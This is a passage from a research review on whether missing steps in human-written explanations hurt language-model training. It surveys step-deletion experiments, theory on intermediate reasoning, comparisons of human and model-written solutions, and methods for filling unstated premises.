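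Take a chain of three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, in which each variable matches the one before it 90% of the time. If A is "yes", the true probability that C is "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The direct estimate is 0.5. Suppose the penalty has lowered the model's estimate of the probability that neighbours match from 0.90 to 0.86. The stepwise estimate, which goes through B, is then 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.76. The direct estimate is off by 0.32 and the stepwise estimate by 0.06.

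Prystawski and colleagues then trained small language models on artificial data from networks of 100 variables, in which certain pairs of variables never appeared in the same sample. When each sample covered a small neighbourhood of related variables, writing out intermediate variables made the models' predictions for those pairs more accurate. Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help, and intermediate steps helped little when each sample showed nearly all the variables.

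In these experiments, when two variables had occurred together in training, models predicted one from the other almost perfectly without any intermediate steps. When a model chose its own intermediate variables, about 30% of its chains had a gap between the two variables, yet its predictions were about as good as with the ideal chain.

The theory is about steps that a model writes when answering, whereas a gap is in the text it learns from. A training example with a gap still puts the two ends of the jump together. A model that trains on "France's capital has an oceanic climate" can learn that fact directly, but it learns little about the capital of Peru. If the theory carries over, a gap should do little harm when the same jump recurs throughout the data, as the one from "pickup truck" to "truck" does, and more harm when every problem needs a different jump, as in arithmetic. The researchers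 caution that their results apply less to methods that show a model examples of reasoning.

### Tasks that a model cannot learn without the steps

For some tasks, intermediate steps determine whether a model learns anything. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves this for a puzzle about strings of 0s and 1s. Only half of the positions in the string matter, and the learner is not told which half. The answer is whether those positions hold an odd or an even number of 1s.

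Suppose the string has eight digits and the four that matter are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The intermediate steps process these digits in pairs. The first pair has an odd number of 1s and the second an even number, so the total is odd.

Without the steps, a model that has found three of the four positions still does no better than a coin flip, because the fourth digit can reverse the answer. Partial progress therefore doesn't lower the training error. The number of updates needed grows exponentially with the length of the string, at least in standard training where every update uses all the data. With the steps, each prediction depends on only two earlier values, and the number of updates grows polynomially.

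Wies and colleagues extended the positive half of the result to every task a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the training data spell out enough of the computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks are impossible to learn efficiently from questions and answers alone.

The proof assumes a simple, very wide recurrent network, an older design than the transformer used in today's language models. It also assumes that the training data include every intermediate result and that all of them are correct. An experiment with a transformer gave a similar result. The transformer easily learned the puzzle for strings of 32 digits when it was trained with the steps, but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

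An explanation with a gap lies between these extremes because it supplies some of the steps. The researchers leave open how much a few steps would help, but they give a formula for how much training is enough. That amount grows polynomially with the number of steps but exponentially with the number of earlier values that each step depends on. If a solution to the puzzle leaves out the results for pairs, the next step depends on four digits instead of two. If it also leaves out the results for fours, the next step depends on eight. Scattered gaps might therefore do little harm, while several missing steps in a row could do a great deal. This does not strictly follow from the proof, since a model might need less training than the formula gives.

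### Deleting steps from MetaMathQA

*Mind the Gap* reports an experiment that isolates the effect of missing steps much better than comparing CoS-E with ECQA does. The researchers made damaged copies of MetaMathQA, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and trained the same model on each copy. (This was a preliminary test for the paper's main project, a model that fills gaps in.)

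They treated each line of a solution as a step. In three of the copies they deleted one, two or three lines at random from each solution, or fewer if the solution was too short. In a fourth they deleted everything except the final statement of the answer, which all the copies kept. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 updates on each version. Every ten updates they tested it on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 school word problems.

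The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Training solutions | After 200 updates | Average, updates 110–200 | Range, updates 110–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.63 | 69.4 | 67.63–70.51 |
| One line deleted | 62.77 | 64.7 | 62.47–66.64 |
| Two lines deleted | 60.35 | 56.4 | 48.75–61.79 |
| Three lines deleted | 39.80 | 35.7 | 27.45–48.37 |
| Final answer statement only | 13.65 | 16.1 | 13.65–17.66 |

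The scores after 200 updates are not very reliable, because accuracy fluctuated widely when more lines were missing. With three lines deleted, the model scored 48.37% after 110 updates, 27.45% after 190 and 39.80% after 200. The random choice of 1,319 test problems could explain a difference of two or three points, but not the 12-point rise over the last ten updates, so the model itself must have changed.

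Over the last ten tests, the models trained on solutions with one, two and three lines deleted scored on average about 5, 13 and 34 points below the model trained on complete solutions. These averages are a better guide than the last test alone, where the model trained with two lines deleted happened to do well and was only 7 points behind.

The ranking of the five versions is much more certain than the size of the losses. In all 19 tests from update 20 onwards, the model did worse the more lines were missing.

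Training on the worst of the partial solutions, those with three lines deleted, was apparently worse than not training at all. Without any training on MetaMathQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.15% on GSM8K when the prompt included four worked examples. After training on those partial solutions, it never reached that score. The comparison is rough, because the trained models got no examples in the prompt and the researchers checked their answers more strictly. Still, a model that gets half the problems right can evidently do much of the arithmetic, so at least part of the damage probably came from learning to skip steps as the solutions did.

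Memorisation is a less likely cause. The model was trained on about 25,600 solutions (128 per update), or 6% of the dataset, so it had little opportunity to memorise individual jumps. However, MetaMathQA contains many rewordings of the same problems.

### How far the result applies to human omissions

The deletions were random, whereas people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone explaining the baker's problem would probably include "96 − 15 = 81" but might well leave out that the baker packs only the rolls that are left. A model could probably fill in that step more easily than a missing calculation, so random deletion may exaggerate the harm from the gaps people leave.

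But a step that is obvious to the writer can still be hard for the model, just as the decisions the surgeons left unstated would be hard for a learner.

*Learning What to Learn* (2026) describes two scores, both assigned by a language model, that could help to compare human gaps with random ones. "Importance" rates how badly deleting a step weakens the remaining solution's support for the answer. "Jumpiness" rates how hard it would be for a small language model to get from the text so far to the next step. An important step can be easy to recover, and random deletion can remove steps of any kind. If the gaps in human solutions turned out to be less jumpy than those in the damaged copies of MetaMathQA, the experiment's losses would overestimate the effect of gaps in human writing.

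A language model wrote most of the solutions in MetaMathQA by answering reworded versions of existing problems. Such solutions tend to spell out their steps, so deleting a line may leave a more abrupt gap than a person would leave by skipping a step.

Deletion also made the solutions shorter. Removing three lines may leave little of a solution to a school problem, and the model trains on less text with each update. The experiment did not include equally short solutions without gaps, so some of the loss could be due to length. It also used one fairly small model and one easy test, with problems much like those in the training data.

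### Larger models and longer traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, deleted steps from training data for a model four times as large, Qwen2.5-32B. They used 4,618 reasoning traces that ended in correct answers. Each trace had a long section of thinking followed by a tidy worked solution, and they changed only the thinking. Besides deleting steps, they tried putting steps in random order and inserting extra ones. The average accuracies on four mathematics tests, in percent, were:

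| Share of steps changed | Deleted | Shuffled | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 62.3 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| 67% | 53.5 | 57.2 | 52.0 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 56.1 | 44.5 |

The model scored 66.3% after training on intact traces and 56.7% with no training on traces. Training on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted lowered its score below 56.7%. Deleting three lines also made training worse than no training in *Mind the Gap*.

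The loss from deleting a third of the steps is less certain. All of the 4-point drop comes from one test, AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems. The model solved five fewer of them and did about as well as before on the other three tests combined.

Inserting steps did about as much harm as deleting them, and more harm than deleting them when the researchers changed every step. So a missing step is one of several things that can make a solution hard to follow.

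Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaps hurt because they make a number difficult to compute. They replaced digits in the traces with random ones, producing nonsense like "1 + 1 = 3". No model could compute those numbers from the preceding text, however complete the steps were. Average accuracy was still 64.2% with half of the digits replaced and 62.0% with 70% replaced. It fell to 2.7% only when every digit was random.

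A likely explanation is that a 32-billion-parameter model can already do the arithmetic and mainly learns from the traces how to set out its reasoning. If so, a gap harms such a model by teaching it to skip steps in its own reasoning. For a model that hasn't yet learned the skill, the difficulty of predicting what comes after the gap may matter more.

The effect of a missing step also depends on whether later steps rely on it. Li, Xi and colleagues had two models solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, kept only the traces that ended in correct answers, and deleted a random 10% of the steps from each trace. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B on the resulting traces.

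In traces from gpt-oss-120b, one of the two models, about 75% of the steps follow directly from what came before and 23% start a new idea. DeepSeek-R1 changes direction more often, with 62% of its steps following directly and 33% starting new ideas, many of which it soon abandons. Deleting steps clearly hurt the models trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces but made little difference to those trained on DeepSeek-R1's, and sometimes raised their scores. This contrast held for Qwen3-8B when the researchers deleted 20% or 30% of the steps.

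DeepSeek-R1's traces lost more steps in total, since they averaged about 260 steps in a sample, compared with about 113 for gpt-oss-120b's. The number of missing steps is therefore a poor predictor of the harm. A short textbook solution is probably more like the deductive traces, because it has few detours and most of its lines rely on earlier ones.

Other researchers have shortened training solutions without any loss in performance. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) mixed complete solutions with shortened ones in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, and Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) cut out the middle of long traces in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*.

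### Reading a gap and learning from one

Large models can often fill gaps in a solution given in the prompt. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested this with partial solutions that skipped steps. Accuracy fell by only about 2% on average, and most large models lost little or nothing. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost 3%, and the smaller Ministral 3B lost 15%. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the missing steps and finished the calculation, while Ministral 3B guessed.

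Training on a gap is different because the model can't write the missing steps. If it has to reproduce "81" straight after line 1, writing "96 − 15 =" first counts as an error, even though it is sensible. This may be why the score of the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B fell more in the deletion experiment, where even a single missing line lowered its score by about 5 points.

### Beyond mathematics

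Evidence from other subjects is thin. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) tested programming and found that most models' success on hard problems collapsed with 10% fewer reasoning steps, though two models' success didn't collapse even with 20% to 40% fewer. The experiment shortened the reasoning of already trained models, so it doesn't show what they would learn from incomplete examples.

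*Reasoning Core* (2026) reports a training experiment in which models did worse when their training examples listed every step than when the examples gave only the answer. The tasks included working out the grammatical structure of a string and finding a path through a network. The listed steps were correct and covered every operation of a standard algorithm for finding the answer. The models still did worse when the lists were shortened and when both kinds of training had the same budget.

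This is consistent with the theorem about strings of 0s and 1s, which concerns learning the task itself. *Reasoning Core* measured how well training carried over to a separate set of reasoning tasks and to predicting ordinary web text. A model might learn a path-finding algorithm best from a full record of its operations and still gain little from that record for anything else.

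## Are missing steps the real problem with human-written reasoning?

Missing steps are probably only part of the problem. Human solutions also differ from a model's own in wording, order and layout, and researchers have improved human-written training data by changing these without asking for more steps. Some omissions do no harm, because the missing step was redundant or the model could infer it.

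### Detailed solutions by competition mathematicians

If human solutions fail because they are too brief, experts who write everything down should produce better ones. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, tried this with volunteers who had competed in mathematics contests and were now students, professors and engineers. The volunteers solved 50 problems from an online forum, most of them at the level of American high-school contests. Their solutions went through four versions:

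1. The volunteers wrote out their thinking in great detail, with instructions not to copy the style of reasoning models.
2. They divided each solution into phases with headings such as "Let's try another approach", and used "But wait..." to mark a mistake or an obstacle.
3. They added a part that works through special or simplified cases, as a teacher might.
4. They reordered the steps to match the order in which someone might discover them.

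Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each version. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, had written for the same 50 problems, and on solutions by a model that does not write long traces. Each fine-tuned model tried each of 256 contest problems 64 times. Pass@1 is the average share of correct attempts, and majority vote counts a problem as solved if the most common answer is right.

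| Training data | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that saw sample traces | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
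| Ordinary model's solutions | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Reasoning model's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

The human solutions were nearly as long as the traces, so a shortage of text cannot explain the difference. Extra detail did not help, although the four human versions scored too close together for their ranking to mean much. Du and colleagues did not count gaps, and a long solution can still skip steps. But if gaps were the main cause, three rounds of revision should have closed some of them and raised the score.

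Du and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps is part of the problem. A model's solution might show that angles A and B of a triangle are equal, then that B and C are equal, and then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People usually write up a solution after finding it, so they tend to state first that the triangle is equilateral and then give the reasons.

When a solution states its conclusion before the support, a model in training has to predict "the triangle is equilateral" before it has seen the reasons. A solution can therefore be complete for someone who reads all of it and still have gaps for a model that reads from left to right. Version 4 was meant to fix this, but it scored only 0.6 points more than version 3 and less than version 1. Either the reordering did not go far enough or order was not the main problem.

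They also suggest that a consistent pattern is hard to learn from 50 examples because several people wrote the solutions in different styles. The edited versions fit this idea. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to keep the content of version 4 and add self-checking, but it shortened the text instead, apparently by removing repetition. When given sample traces as a guide, it cut the text by more than half, and the score rose from 4.5% to 10.0%. Missing steps can hardly explain why a much shorter text worked better, and Du and colleagues credit the improvement to its more consistent structure.

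Consistency alone was not enough to match the traces, since training on thousands of uniform solutions from the ordinary model gave a score of only about 12%. Training on 50 traces with wrong final answers still gave 21.2%, and removing the ten most common stock phrases, such as "but wait", still left a score of 18.7%. The traces' advantage therefore did not depend on correct answers or on those phrases. Du and colleagues conclude that the structure of the exploration matters most, but they did not isolate its effect.

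The comparison also favours the traces. Du and colleagues tested several learning rates, which control how far each update changes the model, on the 50 traces and used the best one for all the data. The traces gave 6.5% at ten times that rate and 8.5% at a tenth of it. The human solutions might have done better with a rate chosen for them, so the true difference may be smaller than 14 points.

### Text unlike the model's own

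In the distribution-mismatch account, even a complete solution may be hard for a model to learn from if it is unlike anything the model would write. A person's solution contains many choices of word, notation and order that the model would not have made, and training has to push the model towards all of them, including those unrelated to the reasoning.

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, call the opposite of mismatch "familiarity" and measure it with perplexity:

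perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

Before fine-tuning, models had lower perplexity on solutions written by language models than on human solutions to the same problems, even when a different model had written the solutions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity is calculated from the sum of the log-probabilities of a solution's tokens, which is the same sum that fine-tuning maximizes.

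A missing step raises perplexity too, because it makes the next token harder to predict, like the "81" in the baker's problem. High perplexity therefore doesn't show whether a text has gaps or just an unfamiliar style. But style affects tokens throughout a solution, while a gap mostly affects the token or two that follow it, so the average over a long solution probably reflects style more than gaps.

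To separate familiarity from detail, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand human solutions in two ways. One kept the human style and added steps, and the other used GPT-4's own style. In a third version, GPT-4 solved the problems itself. (For ECQA, it saw the correct answers.) They trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples of each kind, with these accuracies:

| Training solutions | GSM8K | Contest algebra | ECQA |
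|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| Expanded in the human style | 50.6% | 22.3% | 68.0% |
| Expanded in GPT-4's style | 57.4% | 23.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4's own solutions | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |

Adding steps in the human style raised the GSM8K score by 7 points. This supports the idea that gaps matter, although some of GPT-4's wording may have entered the expanded solutions. Expanding the solutions in GPT-4's style instead raised the score by another 7 points, with slightly less text. GPT-4's own solutions were much shorter than either expansion and worked best. With Llama-2-13B, the differences were smaller and less consistent, and expanding the algebra solutions in the human style lowered the score.

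Ren and colleagues also tried to hold the content fixed. They had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 write answers and then paraphrase them, and sorted the results into sets with lower perplexity (more familiar) and higher perplexity (less familiar). On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% with GPT-4's more familiar answers and 23.1% with the less familiar ones. The less familiar set did worse in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 10.7 points. This is the most direct evidence for the mismatch account, provided the paraphrases kept every step.

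GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Mistral and might have improved the solutions in ways other than style. Ren and colleagues therefore had Mistral rewrite the human solutions. They discarded rewrites with wrong answers, which left 74% of the GSM8K solutions and 24% of the algebra solutions. The GSM8K score still rose from 43.4% to 51.0%. On algebra, training on the rewrites gave a score of 19.6%, compared with 17.4% for the human solutions to the same problems. Mistral could have filled gaps as it rewrote, but only gaps it could already fill.

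In a stricter test, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025, *Shape of Thought*) asked a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to paraphrase human solutions to contest problems without adding any detail. The paraphrases raised the best score from 17% to 20% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Paraphrased solutions to programming problems also raised the scores of all three models they tried, by 5 to 18 points.

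These gains are hard to attribute to lower perplexity, because paraphrasing the contest solutions lowered it only from 4.00 to 3.87. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the less familiar algebra answers had more than twice the perplexity of the familiar ones. Perplexity may be a poor measure of what makes a text easy to learn from, or the paraphrases may have differed from the originals in some other way, perhaps by making an implicit step explicit despite the instructions. Chandra and colleagues also report the highest score from each training run, which tends to inflate all the results. The smaller model's gain is only 15 problems out of the 500 on their test.

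Text that a model finds easy to predict does not necessarily make good training data. Chandra and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model on solutions that the larger Gemma model had deliberately filled with invented formulas and false lemmas. Before training, the small model found these about as easy to predict as correct solutions from the same source, and much easier than human ones. It scored 8% after training on them, compared with 17% for human solutions and 23% for the correct model-written ones. Training on solutions that were wrong by accident gave a higher score, 19%, probably because most of their steps were sound.

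### Human explanations in a prompt

A model can also learn from explanations given as worked examples in its prompt, without any training. Itoku, Theil and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, used this method at Amazon to connect lists of skills and responsibilities. The model had to decide whether one concept is required for another, such as verbal communication for mentoring a colleague. Annotators had agreed on labels for 973 pairs and written 314 explanations.

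The researchers tested prompts that had only an instruction and prompts that also had examples, each with an explanation written by a human or a model. The F1 scores below combine the share of a model's choices that are right with the share of all the right choices that it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Prompt | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking |
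|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 10 human explanations | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 10 model-written explanations | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50 human explanations | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 50 model-written explanations | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Human explanations helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest one, with or without thinking. Model-written explanations did better than human ones in every comparison, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored slightly lower with ten of them than with the instruction alone.

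These results do not separate style from completeness. The one-sentence human explanation for the mentoring pair states that mentoring requires sharing knowledge and giving feedback "through effective verbal communication", but does not explain why a mentor could not do this in writing. The model-written explanation breaks mentoring into parts and explains why written messages would not be enough. It is better organized and also includes the missing step.

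The model-written explanations also had the advantage of selection. An automatic procedure generated six candidates for each example and kept those that worked best on validation data. Itoku and colleagues describe no such selection for the human explanations.

### When leaving steps out does no harm

If gaps always did damage, cutting a large piece out of a good solution would make it worse training data. Hwang and colleagues found that this depends on where the cut falls. They treated each block of text between blank lines as a step. In one set of 1,000 traces, they kept the first 100 and last 100 steps of each trace and deleted whatever lay between, which removed about 20% of all the tokens. In a larger set, they kept 200 steps at each end. As a control, they kept the same number of steps chosen at random. The average accuracies on two mathematics tests and one science test, in percent,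 were:

| Model and traces | Complete | Middle removed | Random steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, small set | 73.51 | 75.19 | 70.92 |
| Qwen3-8B, small set | 63.91 | 64.48 | 58.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, large set | 65.78 | 67.50 | 64.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, large set | 58.97 | 60.04 | 57.45 |

The gains from removing the middle are small. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's increase comes from AIME 2024, where the model tried 30 problems three times each and got four more answers right out of 90. It is safer to conclude that the cut did no harm. Random deletion lowered the average in all four rows.

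Scattered gaps did harm but one long gap did not, which is the reverse of what the theorem about strings of 0s and 1s might suggest. The difference probably comes from what the deleted steps contained. Three language models labeled samples of steps from the small set. In the middle of the traces, 54% were deductions and 14% were backtracking, which means abandoning an idea. Planning was most common at the start and conclusions at the end. Many of those deductions may belong to attempts that are later abandoned, though Hwang and colleagues did not check whether any particular step was redundant. Random deletion can also remove the plan, the conclusion or a result that later steps use.

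In the small set, the method shortens only traces with more than 200 steps, where detours are most likely. A typical human solution has far fewer steps, so the method would leave it unchanged.

Another of Hwang and colleagues' results is harder to explain by missing steps. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to shorten the traces to about half their length while keeping every essential step. Qwen2.5-32B's average fell from 73.51% to 60.08%, far more than with random deletion. If Claude followed the instruction, the shortened traces kept the needed inferences but lost the exploratory style. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the rewriting disrupted word patterns and the structure of the reasoning. The rewriting also removed more text than the other methods, so the comparison is not exact.

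"Harmless" here means harmless to the final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling 10% of the tokens in some sentences of the training traces hardly changed models' accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but none of the traces those models wrote passed a validity check.

### Teaching a model to skip steps

A model can also learn to leave out steps that do matter to the argument. Liu and colleagues used three artificial tasks: rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding long numbers, and following a list of turns to find the final direction. They trained a model on complete solutions, then asked it to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps. They kept the short solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the complete ones, and repeated the process five times. Finally, they trained a new model on the mixture.

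The fresh models solved familiar problems in fewer steps with almost no loss of accuracy, and often did better on longer ones. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy on the longest lists of turns rose from 42.0% to 51.8%. On additions with more digits than in training, it rose from 0.1% to 14.0%, because the model had learned to add several digits in one step.

The complete solutions were still necessary. On the equations, the smaller model phi-3-mini had these accuracies:

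| Training solutions | Familiar problems | Longer problems | Longest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete only | 99.6% | 98.0% | 4.1% |
| Shortened only | 98.7% | 93.7% | 7.9% |
| Both | 99.9% | 99.0% | 11.1% |

Training on shortened solutions alone lowered accuracy on the longer problems by about 4 points. Human explanations usually come in only one version, so a model trained on an expert's abbreviated solution usually doesn't also see a complete version.

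The shortened solutions also differ from human ones in who chose the omissions. The model skipped the steps itself and still reached the right answer, so the data contained only omissions it could already handle. For two of the tasks, Liu and colleagues started with some omissions designed by people, such as leaving out pairs that cancel (right then left) in the lists of turns. These changed Llama-2's accuracy very little, and the improvement came only after the model had chosen its own omissions. However, the later rounds also contained more shortened solutions, which may explain part of the improvement.

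The method did not carry over to ordinary word problems. On GSM8K, five rounds shortened the average solution only from 4.23 steps to 4.08, and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.4%. When the model tried to use fewer steps, it often made mistakes. Liu and colleagues take this result as a sign that complex problems often need the whole chain of reasoning. They contrast their gradual shortening with work that aims to remove written reasoning altogether, such as *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* by Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024).

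### Needed by whom?

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that an omission harms a model only when later steps depend on the missing one and the model cannot supply it. Later steps often don't depend on the deleted middle of a long trace, and Liu and colleagues' models could supply the steps they skipped on their own. The lines deleted from MetaMathQA probably met both conditions, because the solutions were short and the lines were deleted without regard to what the model could do.

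Under the second condition, the harm depends on the model being trained. Hwang and colleagues compared models of different strength and found that, with the small set of traces, removing the middle of each trace helped only models that scored above roughly 60 to 65 on tests of general knowledge. In their view, weaker models cannot reliably reconstruct what is missing.

The two conditions do not account for everything. The paraphrases that asked for no new detail, and the traces that Claude shortened, suggest that wording and structure have an effect of their own. To measure it, researchers would need four versions of the same human solutions:

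| | Gaps left in | Gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Human wording | A | B |
| Model wording | C | D |

If each letter stands for a model's accuracy after training on that version, then

effect of completeness = ½ · [(B − A) + (D − C)]

effect of wording = ½ · [(C − A) + (D − B)]

Chandra and colleagues compared A with C. Ren and colleagues' results for Mistral on GSM8K give rough values for A (43.4%), B (50.6%) and D (57.4%), but not for C. If C were about 50%, completeness and wording would each add about 7 points. If C were 57%, completeness would add about 4 points on average and wording about 10, and filling gaps would add almost nothing once a model had rewritten the solution.

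The original writers should fill the gaps in version B, because a model that adds steps also tends to change the wording. Someone would then have to count the gaps in all four versions, since rewriting can add or lose steps unnoticed. A fifth version, with harmless repetition in place of the missing steps, would control for length. Each version would need its own learning rate and several training runs. Running the experiment on models of different strengths would show whether stronger ones gain less from filled gaps. Du and colleagues have released all four versions of their volunteers' solutions, which could be a starting point, though 50 problems may be too few to detect a difference of a few points.

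## Can annotators or theorem provers add the missing premises?

Annotators and theorem provers can both add many of the missing premises. Trained annotators who had to justify every step needed about 20 minutes per question. A language model working with a theorem prover, a program that checks formal proofs, raised the share of valid explanations from 41% to 95% on e-SNLI and from 7% to 73% on WorldTree. But a proof can succeed because of a false premise or a mistranslation into formal logic, and the researchers did not train any model on the repaired explanations.

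### Stricter rules for writers

For each ECQA question, a worker listed facts that support the right option and facts that count against each wrong one, then combined them into one explanation. This makes it hard to skip an option, but it doesn't ensure that each fact is enough to justify accepting or rejecting its option. For example, "A cat can meow but cannot see the king" covers both options without explaining why a cat could not see a king.

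The e-SNLI web page had a different highlighting rule for each label. Workers had to highlight at least one word of the premise for entailment and at least one word of each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also required the explanation to include some words the worker had not highlighted, because they thought a correct explanation should state a link between the key words.

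The explanation about the man leaning over a truck shows that a word can satisfy that last rule without giving a reason. Its word "implies" appears in neither sentence of the pair, so the worker cannot have highlighted it.

Comparing explanations by different workers would not reliably reveal missing steps either. Three workers explained each pair in the test set, and their wording overlapped little. The third explanation scored 22.5 against the other two on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100.

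### Trees in which every step must follow

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter standard for 1,840 school-science questions. Each explanation in its dataset, EntailmentBank, is a tree whose lowest level consists of facts, mostly from a later version of WorldTree. The annotator combines two or more facts, writes down the intermediate conclusion, and continues until the last conclusion states the answer. For example, one step combines the facts that reflective objects reflect light and that a mirror is a reflective object to conclude that a mirror reflects light.

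WorldTree lists its facts in no stated order, so the reader has to work out which ones support which. A missing fact is easier to notice in a tree, because it leaves a particular step unsupported. Annotators could also write new facts when the collection lacked one they needed.

Three trained students built the trees. Each step had to be a single inference, and the tree had to include everything a young child would need to know. A different annotator then reviewed every step. The trees average 3.2 steps, and the longest has 17. The work took about 600 paid hours, or about 20 minutes per tree. At that rate, the 570,000 pairs in e-SNLI would take 190,000 hours, though most of those pairs need much less explaining.

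Even these trees can have gaps in strict logic, because a step only had to be something a person would typically infer. For example, one step goes from "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection" to the conclusion that the shell is usually hard *for* protection, but the two facts do not establish the purpose of the hardness.

Dalvi and colleagues trained T5 models with 11 billion parameters to write such trees. When a model received exactly the right facts, 35% of its trees matched the annotators' perfectly. People who reviewed a sample of 50 trees judged 58% correct, a higher share because the same facts can often form more than one valid tree. When the model had to work from the whole collection of facts, only 3% matched.

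The errors suggest that training on careful explanations doesn't stop a model from leaving gaps in its reasoning. In 47% of the invalid steps in a sample, the conclusion did not follow from the facts in that step. The model had used a fact from elsewhere in its input without including it in the step.

### Recovering unstated premises in arguments

Researchers who study arguments have tried adding the missing premises to finished texts. *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (Becker, Korfhage and Frank, 2019) used 719 pairs of statements, either adjacent or directly related in the argument, from 112 short texts on controversial questions. Each text had about five statements. Two trained annotators decided whether the text made the connection between the two statements fully explicit. If it did not, they added as few sentences as possible, each preferably stating one fact. A third person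 combined the two annotators' versions into a final one.

In one pair, the writer argues that capital punishment is not a solution because courts may make mistakes. The annotators added that courts decide on capital punishment and that "Mistakes don't lead to solutions." With these premises, the argument would apply equally to prison sentences, which courts also impose. Another reader might have added that nobody can undo an execution, which makes a better argument. Readers can't tell from the text alone which premise the writer had in mind.

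Becker and colleagues measured agreement by how far apart the two annotators' words were in meaning. The distance is zero for identical texts and has no fixed maximum. The average was 1.97, which they considered close enough because a similar German project had reached 1.89 after several rounds of revision. But a small distance shows only that the annotators used similar words. The measure leaves out very common words, which may include "don't", so "Mistakes lead to solutions" could count as nearly identical to the sentence above.

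General statements about a kind of thing made up 84% of the added sentences, compared with 64% of the original texts. The rule about changes in the environment that was missing from the bean-plant explanation is also a general statement.

Stahl, Düsterhus and colleagues (2023) studied essays by people learning English, in a paper also called *Mind the Gap* but unrelated to the one on mathematics. They had no essays with marked gaps, so they made gaps by deleting sentences, using a scoring procedure to pick ones that were central to the essay and contributed to its quality. In one essay, the writer states that society now considers smoking wrong and that this is why governments ban it in restaurants. The deleted sentence between these two statements said that smoking is unhealthy.

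Five English speakers compared 200 arguments with their shortened versions. In 61% of cases, they judged that the deletion had weakened the support for the conclusion or made the conclusion less clear. They saw no difference in 29% and an improvement in 10%. They judged that deleting random sentences did harm in 53.5% of cases. The judges often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.25 between their ratings.

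Stahl and colleagues then trained a model with 134 million parameters to decide whether a sentence was missing at a marked position. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer, and it missed 36% of the gaps. Another model, with 400 million parameters, wrote sentences to fill the gaps. On a five-point scale where 3 means the sentence neither strengthens nor weakens the argument, its sentences averaged 3.13 and the deleted originals 3.64. Both models are very small by current standards.

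### Repair with a theorem prover

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, automated both the search for gaps and the repair. The team includes two of the three researchers behind the human audit of e-SNLI, QASC and WorldTree. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, combines a language model with the theorem prover Isabelle:

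1. The language model translates the premise, explanation and hypothesis into formal logic. Each sentence of the explanation becomes an axiom, which a proof may use without justification. The theorem to prove is that the hypothesis follows from the premise.
2. Isabelle checks that the formulas are well formed, and the model gets up to three attempts to correct mistakes such as missing brackets.
3. The model drafts a proof in English, noting which sentences it needs, and then writes the proof formally.
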